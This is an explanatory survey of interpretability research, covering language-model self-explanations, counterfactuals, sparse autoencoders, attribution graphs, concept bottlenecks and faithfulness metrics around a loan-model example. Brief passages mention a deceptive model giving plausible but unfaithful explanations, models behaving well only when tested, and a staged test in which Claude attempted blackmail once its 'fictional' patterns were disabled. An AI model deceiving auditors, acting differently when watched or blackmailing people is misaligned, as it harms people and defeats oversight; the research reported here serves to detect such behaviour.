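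Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on tasks that a model can't do without it, such as some difficult calculations. A model can easily decide on a résumé without writing out any steps, then give a reason that sounds acceptable. If the suggestion is right, which is plausible, written reasoning is least reliable for the kind of judgement that applicants most often want explained.

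### Asking what would have changed the answer

An applicant can also ask a language model for a counterfactual. The lender can check it, like any other counterfactual, by running the model on the changed application.

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested whether seven models could revise inputs from six datasets so that their own answers would change. After Llama 3.1 70B solved a problem about the weight of a box of sweets, the researchers asked it to revise the problem so that it would answer 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26 when given that problem afresh. On mathematics problems, most models gave the intended answer to their own revised problems less than 10% of the time.

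The result also depends on whether the earlier conversation is still part of the input. On an income prediction task, Llama 3.3 70B's edits had the intended effect 67% of the time in a new conversation and 99% of the time in the original one. The original conversation contains the answer the edit was supposed to produce, so only the new conversation is a proper test.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models on film reviews and language inference. Each model labelled a text, edited it as little as possible to reverse that label, and then labelled the edited version. The flip rate is the share of labels that changed. Closeness is 1 minus the ratio of edits to the length of the longer text, so a score of 1 means no change. The table gives results for six of the models with the simplest prompt.

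| Model | Reviews: flip rate | Reviews: closeness | Inference: flip rate | Inference: closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3% | 0.50 | 22% | 0.75 |
| Llama 8B | 80% | 0.70 | 65% | 0.76 |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 0.88 | 87% | 0.78 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 0.61 | 53% | 0.76 |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 0.73 | 80% | 0.79 |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 0.78 | 94% | 0.77 |

Across all the settings, the flip rate was about 12 percentage points higher with each doubling of model size. A closeness of 0.78 means that the edits amount to more than a fifth of the text's length, far more than deleting one "not", although Kalyvas and colleagues describe them as close to the originals.

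Models were also asked to list the words responsible for a label and then change only those words. This usually produced smaller edits, and more of the changes fell on passages that people had marked as evidence. It didn't consistently increase the share of edits that changed the model's label, and sometimes reduced it, so the explanations looked better without being more accurate about the model.

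A high flip rate on film reviews is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. If a model rewrites a hostile review as an enthusiastic one, almost any competent classifier will change its label. A model that can write praise can therefore flip its own label without any information about where its decision boundary lies.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using small tables. In one, which has 1,920 possible rows, the model uses only age and education to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The researchers ran each model on every row, so they knew exactly where its decisions changed and could find the nearest counterfactual. The other tables covered house prices and heart disease.

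When the researchers asked for a counterfactual, the seven models nearly always gave one that worked, but the change was usually much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but overshot the nearest counterfactual by an average of 16%, 42% and 50% of the greatest possible distance on the three tables. When asked what would make a house worth over $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the table 46% of the time. When the researchers instead asked for the smallest change that would work, the average success rate on the income table fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tables, only 15% of the answers to this request gave the nearest counterfactual.

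A language model that made decisions as the loan model does could give the applicant bad advice in the same two ways. It could recommend clearing the debt, clearing the missed payment and staying longer in the job, which would work but demands too much, or it could recommend only staying longer in the job, which wouldn't be enough.

Inconsistent decisions don't account for these failures. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. They found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, whereas Kalyvas and colleagues found a strong effect of size. But the models Mayne and colleagues tested all had at least 27 billion weights where the size is public, while much of the improvement Kalyvas and colleagues found was between models with 1 billion and 8 billion.

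### Training models to report their reasons

These failures don't prove that language models can't report what drives their decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character weighed five attributes, such as ceiling height, using random weights between −100 and 100. The training data contained 50 choices per character but never the weights. A character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so the models couldn't use common sense to guess the weights.

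The researchers used a new set of choices to estimate how heavily each model weighed each attribute, and asked the model in separate conversations what weights it used. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. The correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01 for versions that weren't trained on choices, so the trained models weren't just guessing what people usually prefer.

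Further training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. For choices for new characters, where the models used preferences that the researchers hadn't taught them, the correlation also rose, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

This is good evidence that the reports contain information about the models' decisions. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect, because learning the preferences may also have taught the models to describe them. The choices also followed a simple additive rule, and a report of five weights would not capture the effect of a combination such as high debt with a missed payment.

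In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained models to explain a label with one word. They used occlusion to find the word that most affected the model's confidence in its label, then built explanations from that word in three styles. The model had to name the word, blank it out, or replace it so that the label would change.

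An explanation counted as faithful if the corresponding edit changed the model's label. When the larger of the two models judged the sentiment of tweets, training raised its share of faithful explanations from 14% to 26% for naming the word, from 11% to 20% for blanking it out, and from 30% to 60% for replacing it. Across both models, three tasks and three styles, 15 of the 18 results improved and 3 got worse. Training in one style also helped with the others.

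The percentages are low partly because of how the test works. Removing even the words chosen by occlusion changed the larger model's label only 30% of the time. No one-word explanation can pass if a tweet contains two angry words and either is enough for the label.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, also used planted hints. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the model's answer, and what the new answer would be. It got both parts right 83% of the time, compared with 9% before training. Before this training, it predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the examples so that the answer changed in about half of them.

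The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B the same training to predict Qwen's answers, and it was right only 58% of the time. Qwen's higher accuracy suggests that it can use information about its own workings that another model can't access. Strictly, the trained model describes the original Qwen, since training changes its weights. The researchers also warn that in high-stakes settings, people must still check such reports with more rigorous methods.

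### Faithful or only consistent

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that tests like these measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they only compare a model's outputs with each other. A model could give explanations that are consistent with its answers but don't describe how it computed them, and a deceptive model might do so on purpose. On this view, a test of faithfulness has to examine the network's internals.

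How much this matters depends on the question. Two of the earlier loan formulas used different hidden units but agreed on every applicant's score, so nobody could distinguish them by testing outputs. An applicant who wants to know whether the missed payment led to the refusal doesn't need to distinguish them, but an auditor who suspects that a model behaves well only during tests has much more reason to examine its internal computation.

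The objection also weakens passing results more than failing ones. If changing a name reverses a hiring decision and the explanation denies that the name mattered, the explanation is false however the network works. An explanation that passes may still be wrong about a factor that nobody thought to change. Results for the same explanations can also depend on the test. Dhaini and colleagues found that two recent measures of faithfulness differed substantially in which self-explanations they rated best.

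Li and colleagues suggest that training could also work in the opposite direction, by changing a model's decisions to match its stated reasons. For example, if the explanations from a lender's model said that names had no effect, training could penalize the model whenever changing the name changed its decision. This would correct the decisions as well as the explanations, but the lender would still have to test names and applications that the training hadn't covered.

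## Reading internal features, and building models that can be read

A model's explanation of its answers may fit them without describing how it computed them, so some researchers instead try to split its activations for one input into parts that people can name. Others prefer to train networks whose parts have known meanings from the start. The loan model needs neither approach because its only hidden unit has two named inputs. In a language model, however, superposition can leave individual units without one clear meaning.

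### Splitting activations into named parts

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a finished model. It converts the activations of one layer into a much longer list of numbers that are nearly all zero, then rebuilds the activations from that list. In a simple version,

z = max(0, Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz

where x is the layer's activations, z the long list and x̂ the rebuilt activations. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimize

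‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalizes activity in z. A larger λ leaves fewer entries of z active but gives a worse copy of x. The columns of D have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging D. Researchers call each entry of z a feature, but it is an internal feature, unlike the table columns and words that enter the model.

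The earlier layer of two units stored sport, law and medicine in directions 120 degrees apart, and an autoencoder with three internal features can use the same three directions. For a text about law alone, only the law feature is active, and the autoencoder rebuilds the activations exactly. For a text about sport and law, both features are active at 0.5, so the rebuilt activations are half the right size, a squared error of 25%. A text about all three topics has activations of (0, 0), so no feature is active.

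People label an internal feature by reading texts in which it is active and looking for what they share. These labels can be wrong for the same reasons as the names given to BERT's neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) display texts with weak as well as strong activations, which makes a misleading label easier to spot, but they say their labels are typically still much too coarse to describe exactly when a feature is active. They also wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active for all twelve, so each feature apparently stood for something narrower than "say 'during'".

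A more basic doubt is whether these features come from the model or from the autoencoder. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Korznikov and others in which autoencoders with different random starting points found different sets of features, and random autoencoders matched trained ones on some standard tests. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which develops an alternative. Even so, a sensible label is clearly not enough to show that the model uses a feature.

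### Tracing one answer through the network

An autoencoder shows what is active in a layer, but not how it was computed. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that tracing an autoencoder feature back to earlier ones is hard because each feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear step. A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating a whole feed-forward block. It copies the block's input-output behaviour, whereas an autoencoder rebuilds activations (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026).

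Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can add to the output of that layer's feed-forward block and all later ones. It learns to minimize the errors in all the blocks' outputs plus a penalty for active features. With it, they build an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps behind one answer:

1. Run the prompt through the original model and record its activations and attention weights.
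2. Replace the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder, but keep the recorded attention weights.
3. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the score of the chosen word.
5. Prune the parts that have little influence on that score.
6. Group features with related meanings by hand, then change them in the original model to test the graph.

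The replacement model is local, because the error terms are only right for this prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that such a model behaves identically to the original, but only on the given input. The contribution of a feature s to a later feature t is

A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w(s → t) is the combined weight of all the direct routes from s to t. Fixing the attention weights makes these contributions add up exactly to the input that t receives.

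In the loan model's full graph for the refused applicant, high debt and the missed payment each contribute 1 to the hidden unit, and a constant subtracts 1. The unit contributes 4 to the score, short employment contributes 1 directly, and another constant subtracts 2. The graph shows the applicant that debt and the missed payment affect the score through the same unit, which the Shapley values of 2, 2 and 1 do not show.

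In a language model, the unpruned graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. Smaller graphs are easier to read but leave out more. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs by completeness, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes does not come from error terms. A graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 scored 0.70, and one with 27 scored 0.58.

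### A diagnosis, step by step

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant. She has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. Asked to name one other symptom to check for, the model answers "visual disturbances".

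The graph has three stages. Features for the pregnancy and the symptoms activate a group of features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. The prompt does not contain the word "preeclampsia". The pregnancy contributes most to this group, followed by the blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then activate features for its other signs, including vision problems and protein in the urine, the model's other likely answer. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders are active at the same time.

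To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for other signs of preeclampsia became inactive, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder trouble. This is fairly strong evidence for the graph. The new answer fitted the graph's other diagnosis, which makes it less likely that the suppression changed the answer simply by damaging the network. The researchers had also settled their labels and groups before measuring the effects.

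Occlusion could have shown that the pregnancy affected the answer, but the graph also shows that it did so through a suspected diagnosis, which a doctor could agree or disagree with. However, Lindsey and colleagues chose a textbook case and describe it as a proof of concept. In another of their examples, the model outputs a question about whether a tired, breathless man with swollen ankles has chest pain. Features for a blocked heart artery contribute to this question, but they receive only weak input from the listed symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing one diagnosis with another.

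### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and its reconstruction error is 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues ran a replacement model without error terms for a smaller, 18-layer model. On prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, the replacement chose the same next word only half of the time.

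*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports an improved transcoder that averaged 0.902 on completeness over 100 prompts and 0.617 on a stricter measure, the replacement score. The replacement score is roughly the share of the influence on the answer that can be traced all the way back to the prompt, so more than a third still starts at error terms that nobody can interpret.

Fixing the attention weights leaves another gap that matters for classification. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened in the attention weights. If a lender asked a language model to choose between "A: approve" and "B: refuse", the graph could similarly omit why the model chose one over the other.

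Graphs also show only active features. In the loan model, an applicant with high debt and a clean payment record is approved because the hidden unit stays inactive, so the unit would be missing from this applicant's graph. Researchers can look for inactive features that matter by comparing two similar prompts, but they need some idea of what to compare.

A graph predicts the effects of changes only approximately. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off one feature and measured the effect on another, the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. Predictions were much worse for effects many layers later. A trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, before any follow-up tests, so the method is better suited to investigating a few troubling decisions than to explaining every refusal to the applicant. Outside researchers can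 make these graphs for popular open-weight models with software that Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

### Applying SHAP to internal features

Since graphs take so much work, an analyst might instead treat internal features like the columns of a table and calculate their Shapley values. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on film reviews. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights, and an autoencoder with 32,768 internal features. They trained two classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a review was positive. The linear probe was right about 76% of the time, and the other, a small neural network, was right about 74% of the time.

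SHAP scored the features' contributions to each probe's prediction. The researchers then increased 116 of the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives rank correlations between the scores and these changes. "Importance" compares only their sizes, while "direction" also accounts for whether a feature pushed towards praise or criticism.

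| Method | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| SHAP, neural probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP's correlations were weak but statistically significant for importance, and not significant for direction. The probe's plain weights did better on direction. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed much better with each other on the neural probe, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right about the model.

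These scores are averages over many reviews. SHAP's direction scores for single reviews were better than the averaged ones but still weak, with a correlation of 0.144 among the active features for the linear probe. The methods could pick out the features that changed when the researchers added a phrase expressing an opinion, with a score of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.520 when the researchers instead deleted the one word that carried the opinion, so the influence of something missing was harder to find, as it was with the graphs.

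SHAP may have explained the probes correctly, since a probe can rely on information that GPT-2 stores but hardly uses. The outcome measure was also rough, because the preference for "wonderful" moved in the expected direction in only 77% of the deletions and 70% of the additions. This would limit the correlation even a perfect method could reach.

### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

A newer method, the Jacobian lens, identifies a smaller set of internal patterns. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They use it to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at any point, whether or not it writes them. The lens calculates how changes in each layer's activations affect the model's later output, averaged over many texts. In *No Space Like J-Space*, a commentary on the paper,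 Zvi Mowshowitz says that about 25 of these concepts are typically active at a time, though perhaps only six are distinct because they overlap.

The patterns affect what the model writes. According to The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed Claude's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. In a staged blackmail test, "fake" and "fictional" appeared among the patterns before Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. When the researchers disabled those patterns, the model attempted blackmail in some runs, which an auditor could not have learned from the model's answer alone.

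The method may reveal less about ordinary classification. With all of these patterns suppressed, Claude could no longer draw conclusions in several steps, but it could still classify sentences and answer simple factual questions. If a model can label a review or sort a loan application without these patterns, its reasons may never appear among them. The résumé experiments suggested that written reasoning may have the same weakness.

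### One curve per column

For a table, a lender can avoid the search for hidden features by limiting what the network is able to compute. An additive network has a separate small network for each column and adds up their outputs:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f depends on a single column, so the lender can draw it as a curve. The curve for employment might start at 1 for someone hired last week, fall to 0 after a year and stay there. To explain a refusal, the lender reads one value off each curve. These values and the constant b add up to the score, without sampling or approximation. The curves also show how the model treats everyone else, so they can reveal absurd rules, such as one in a pneumonia model that treated asthma as lowering a patient's risk.

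Two of the earlier problems remain in a milder form. Adding 1 to one curve and subtracting 1 from another leaves every prediction unchanged, so developers usually shift each curve to average zero over the data, which makes the data average the baseline. If two columns are nearly identical, training can split their joint effect between the two curves in many ways.

The main drawback is that curves can't represent combinations. In the loan model, high debt and a missed payment add 4 points only together, so no additive network gives all eight applicants the right score. An additive network can still make the right decisions, as 2A + 2B + C − 3.5 does, but sometimes even that is impossible. Suppose column D records whether an applicant claims to have a job, column E records whether tax records show one, and the lender wants to refuse anyone for whom they disagree. The scores for (1, 0) and (0,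 1) must then be positive, and the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) must not be. No additive network can do this, because the first two scores always have the same total as the last two.

Adding tables for a few pairs of columns solves both problems. The lender could add a small table that contributes 4 points for high debt with a missed payment and nothing otherwise, and the result would match the loan model exactly. People can read a handful of such tables, but not one for each of the 190 possible pairs among 20 columns.

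### Rudin's argument

In a 2019 journal article, Cynthia Rudin argues for models like these. She claims that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model for every input would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model for only 90% of loan applicants, it is wrong about one in ten, and the lender may not know which ones. She also claims that on tables with meaningful columns, readable models are usually about as accurate as opaque ones. By this argument, a lender or a court gains little from an opaque model and risks false explanations.

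The claim about post-hoc explanations is right about simple stand-ins for a model, such as LIME's linear fit or a set of rules trained on the model's decisions, but it goes too far when applied to all post-hoc explanations. "You would have been approved without the missed payment" is a true statement about the loan model, although it is much shorter than the model. A proven sufficient reason holds for every input it covers. These explanations are not wrong, though what they omit can mislead an applicant.

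The accuracy premise is an empirical claim, so argument alone cannot settle it in general. Rudin supports it by observing that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which makes it likely that at least one of them is readable. She also cites rearrest prediction, where a few rules about age, sex and earlier offences did about as well as the commercial system COMPAS. That result is useful to courts that would otherwise buy COMPAS, but a more accurate model than COMPAS could be built. A lender can run a better test on its own records by training an additive network with a few pairs of features alongside the strongest opaque models, then comparing them on loans held out from training. The comparison should now include pretrained networks for tables such as TabPFN, which did not exist when Rudin was writing.

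The examples so far support the premise less well for data other than tables. The prototype networks for text and time series were sometimes less accurate than ordinary networks, and the weight-sparse language models needed far more computing power.

Even if readable models were just as accurate, they may have inputs that nobody can read. An additive network might have a clear curve for an applicant's credit score, but the score itself comes from another company's formula. The lender can correctly tell the applicant that a score of 640 lowered their total by 2 points without knowing why the score was 640.

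### Concepts between the text and the decision

The reply matters more for text, which has no ready-made columns. A concept bottleneck model creates them. One part of the network, φ, reads the input and estimates a list of concepts that people have defined in advance, and another part, ψ, makes the decision from these estimates alone:

x → c = φ(x) → y = ψ(c)

Training needs examples labelled with both the concepts and the right decision, and it penalizes errors in either. If ψ is linear, each concept's contribution is its value times its weight.

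Suppose a lender's network reads letters from applicants, estimates high debt (A), missed payments (B) and short employment (C), and refuses anyone whose score, 2A + 2B + C − 3.5, is positive. For one letter the estimates are 1, 0.9 and 1, so the score is 1.3 and the model refuses the loan. The applicant can then correct the model in a way that no attribution method allows. They see the 0.9 and object that they have never missed a payment. The lender changes that estimate to 0, the score falls to −0.5, and the model approves the loan.

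But φ is an ordinary network, and its estimates may contain more information than their names suggest. This problem is known as concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also contains hidden information about gender. In the lender's model, the estimate for short employment might be 0.7 for letters signed by men and 0.9 for otherwise identical letters signed by women. The arithmetic after the bottleneck would still be exact, but the number labelled "short employment" would also reflect the signer's gender.

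### A language model trained on concepts

Madsen and colleagues built an eight-billion-weight language model, Steerling-8B, around a concept bottleneck. People could not label enough text for this by hand, so the researchers had a language model tag 44 million short passages, grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator to label over a trillion tokens. The score of each possible output word is

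score(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is the part that no concept accounts for. Without a penalty on ρ, training could route nearly everything through it, and the concepts would explain almost nothing.

Their definition of faithfulness has two conditions. An attribution must predict the effect of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance (agreement), and training must have prepared the model for inputs or activations changed in that way (validity). Steerling-8B, for example, was trained to fill in masked words, so a masked word is a familiar input for it. For a model to count as inherently interpretable, its attributed parts must also help compute the output, have accurate descriptions, and account for at least a stated share of the prediction.

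This definition is easier to test than the usual one, but whether an explanation is faithful then depends on the stated set of changes. Steerling-8B's attributions for input words are a form of occlusion, which can count the effect of a combination of inputs twice. In the loan model, occlusion correctly predicts the effect of removing either high debt or the missed payment, so it is faithful for single removals. It is not faithful for removing both, because adding the two values overstates the effect.

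Madsen and colleagues state that inherent interpretability in their sense does not make the whole model understandable. Most of the computation takes place before the concepts, in a transformer as opaque as any other. The model retrieves training texts that it represents as similar to its output, and the researchers do not claim that those texts influenced it.

The developer reports that Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size, each trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. The developer also trained a range of smaller models with and without the concept module, and found that the module reduced performance by a small amount that stayed the same as the models grew. These are the developer's own results. The comparison with other models also can't show how much making the model readable reduces performance, because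 some of the 10% may be due to Steerling-8B's shorter training.

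## How faithfulness is tested, and which methods pass on which data

Researchers test faithfulness indirectly because nobody has a list of a large network's true reasons to compare an explanation with. In some tests, they remove features from the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. In others, they plant a reason in the data, so they know what a faithful explanation should include. Even for the loan model, these tests can favour different explanations of the same refusal.

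### Keeping or removing the stated reasons

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues proposed two tests in 2020 for explanations that pick out a set of words, R:

sufficiency = p(x) − p(only R)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

Here p is the probability of the class the model predicted for the full input x. A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, because its words alone support the prediction, and a high comprehensiveness score, because the prediction weakens without them. To test an attribution, researchers usually take its k highest-scoring features as R.

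The loan model refuses the applicant with a probability of 95%. If zeros represent absence, two possible explanations score as follows.

| Features named | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| High debt and missed payment | 0.95 − 0.88 = 0.07 | 0.95 − 0.27 = 0.68 |
| High debt and short employment | 0.95 − 0.27 = 0.68 | 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83 |

Sufficiency favours high debt and the missed payment, the two features that the refusal depends on. Comprehensiveness favours high debt and short employment, because removing high debt takes away all 4 joint points and removing short employment takes away 1 more. A lender that relied on comprehensiveness alone would tell the applicant about short employment, which never affects a decision, and leave out the missed payment.

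### Predicting the change in the score

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues proposed infidelity in 2019. It treats an attribution as a prediction of how far the score will fall when the input changes:

infidelity = average of ( Σ φᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

where φᵢ is the attribution of feature i and I is a random change, subtracted from the input. Lower is better. The analyst has to decide which changes to average over, and this can determine the result. The table gives the infidelity of two attributions for the refused applicant.

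| Features set to zero | Occlusion (4, 4, 1) | Shapley values (2, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0 | 2.67 |
| Two at a time | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| All three together | 16 | 0 |

A faithfulness test tends to give the best score to the method that most resembles it. Occlusion scores perfectly when the test removes one feature at a time, because its attributions are calculated from those same removals. When the test removes every feature at once, Shapley values match the change in output exactly, because they have to add up to it.

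Faithfulness correlation is similar to infidelity but less strict. It removes random feature sets of a fixed size and correlates the drops in the model's score with the sums of the removed features' attributions, so an attribution can do well even if all its values are twice as large as they should be.

### Retraining without the important features

All of these tests run the model on inputs with gaps, which it may simply handle badly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues tried to get around this problem in 2019 with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

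1. Rank the features of every training and test example with the attribution method.
2. Replace the top share t of them with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network on the altered examples.
4. Calculate the loss of accuracy, and compare it with the loss after removing features at random.

drop(t) = accuracy with all features − accuracy after removing the top share t and retraining

A large drop suggests that the method found informative features. On photographs, several popular methods, including Integrated Gradients, did no better than a random ranking.

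Retraining adapts the network to the gaps, but it also replaces the network being explained. Suppose again that column D always equals A and the lender's model uses only A. A faithful explanation names A. After A is removed, the new network learns to use D, so its accuracy stays the same and the explanation fails the test. If a method removes different features from refused and approved applications, the new network can also learn to predict the decision from which features are missing. ROAR is therefore better for measuring how much information the features carry than for testing an explanation of one network's decision.

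### Planting the answer

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues described another approach in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). They created a reason for the network to use:

1. Insert an artificial word into some of the training texts and set their labels so that the word gives the label away.
2. Train a network and check on new texts that it has learned this shortcut.
3. Explain its predictions for texts that contain the word.
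4. Calculate the share of the top k words that are planted ones, where k is the number of planted words.

Other shortcuts depended on the order of two words or on a word's context. Some of the most popular versions of attribution methods did badly even on simple shortcuts. Scoring each word by the size of its gradient worked remarkably well for BERT, although others had considered this method too simple.

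Testing with a planted word gives better evidence than a removal test, because the researchers know what the network learned and do not have to infer it from damaged inputs. A method that misses the planted word is unreliable. But the word is usually a much stronger and simpler signal than anything in an ordinary film review, so a method that finds it may still miss a reason spread over several sentences.

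### Why the tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four yes/no features for which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different explanation first. The model's score is 20, and removing features 1 to 4 separately lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
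|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The attribution 12, 3, 2, 1 matches the effects of single removals exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 by themselves produce a score of only 1, so they are far from sufficient. Features 2 and 3 by themselves produce 7, the most of the three pairs. Removing features 3 and 4 lowers the score the most, from 20 to 1. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score.

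To find out why such conflicts arise, Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in a common form that specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The measures fell into three groups. Some check whether the attributions predict or track changes in the model's score, others whether disturbing the named features changes that score, and others whether the named features can support the prediction without the rest.

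Shanklin and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement arises because the explanations are ambiguous. A list of two features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. In the loan model, the best list differs between these two meanings. More data and better estimates wouldn't remove the conflict, because the tests correctly measure different things. The choice of test should therefore depend on what people will use the explanation for. The paper works through the example of a lender explaining why it refused credit.

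This account is convincing for the measures it covers, which all run a fixed model on altered inputs. But those measures could also have ordinary measurement problems. For example, if a network reacts oddly to a missing word, that causes error in a test of sufficiency, whatever the purpose of the explanation.

### When the methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues studied how often explanation methods contradict each other. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The data were criminal records, German loan applications, news articles and photographs. For each pair of explanations, their measures included how many of the top k features appeared in both, how many had the same rank, and how many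 had the same sign.

Sarpong and Commey report a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues asked people who use these methods how they handle conflicting explanations, and found that many relied on improvised rules of thumb. A lender with six methods to choose from could run them all and report only the least damaging explanation.

Low agreement doesn't show that any of the methods is wrong. Occlusion gives the missed payment 4 points and Shapley values give it 2 because the two methods measure different things. Agreement doesn't prove correctness either, as the experiments with SHAP on GPT-2's internal features showed.

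Retraining can make explanations disagree even if the lender uses only one method. If two columns are nearly identical, a network may rely mostly on one of them after one training run and mostly on the other after the next. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) presents a proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where complete means that it puts every pair of features in order. A complete ranking that is faithful to each network will change between runs, so a fixed one will be wrong about some of the networks.

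One preprint, which reports checking its mathematics with the proof-checking language Lean, recommends averaging SHAP values over several trained models. Averaging makes the ranking of features steadier, but the result describes the group of models and may be wrong about the one that refused a particular applicant.

### A limit on complete and linear methods

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that attributions satisfying the completeness and linearity axioms can be useless for common questions, such as how income affects the predicted probability that someone will default. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both satisfy these axioms. The theorem assumes a moderately rich class of models, including ones whose output can bend near one input and compensate elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

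The following example uses two risk scores to show how this causes trouble, with x as income in thousands of dollars and zero as the baseline:

steady model: −0.1x

bent model: −0.2x + 0.3·max(0, x − 20)

The steady model and the bent model both give a score of −3 for an income of $30,000. Since income is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to be −3 in both cases. But a $1,000 raise lowers the predicted risk to −3.1 in the steady model and increases it to −2.9 in the bent one, and no one could tell from the attribution which model the lender used. If a score is a sum of several such curves, linearity means the same ambiguity can arise in every column.

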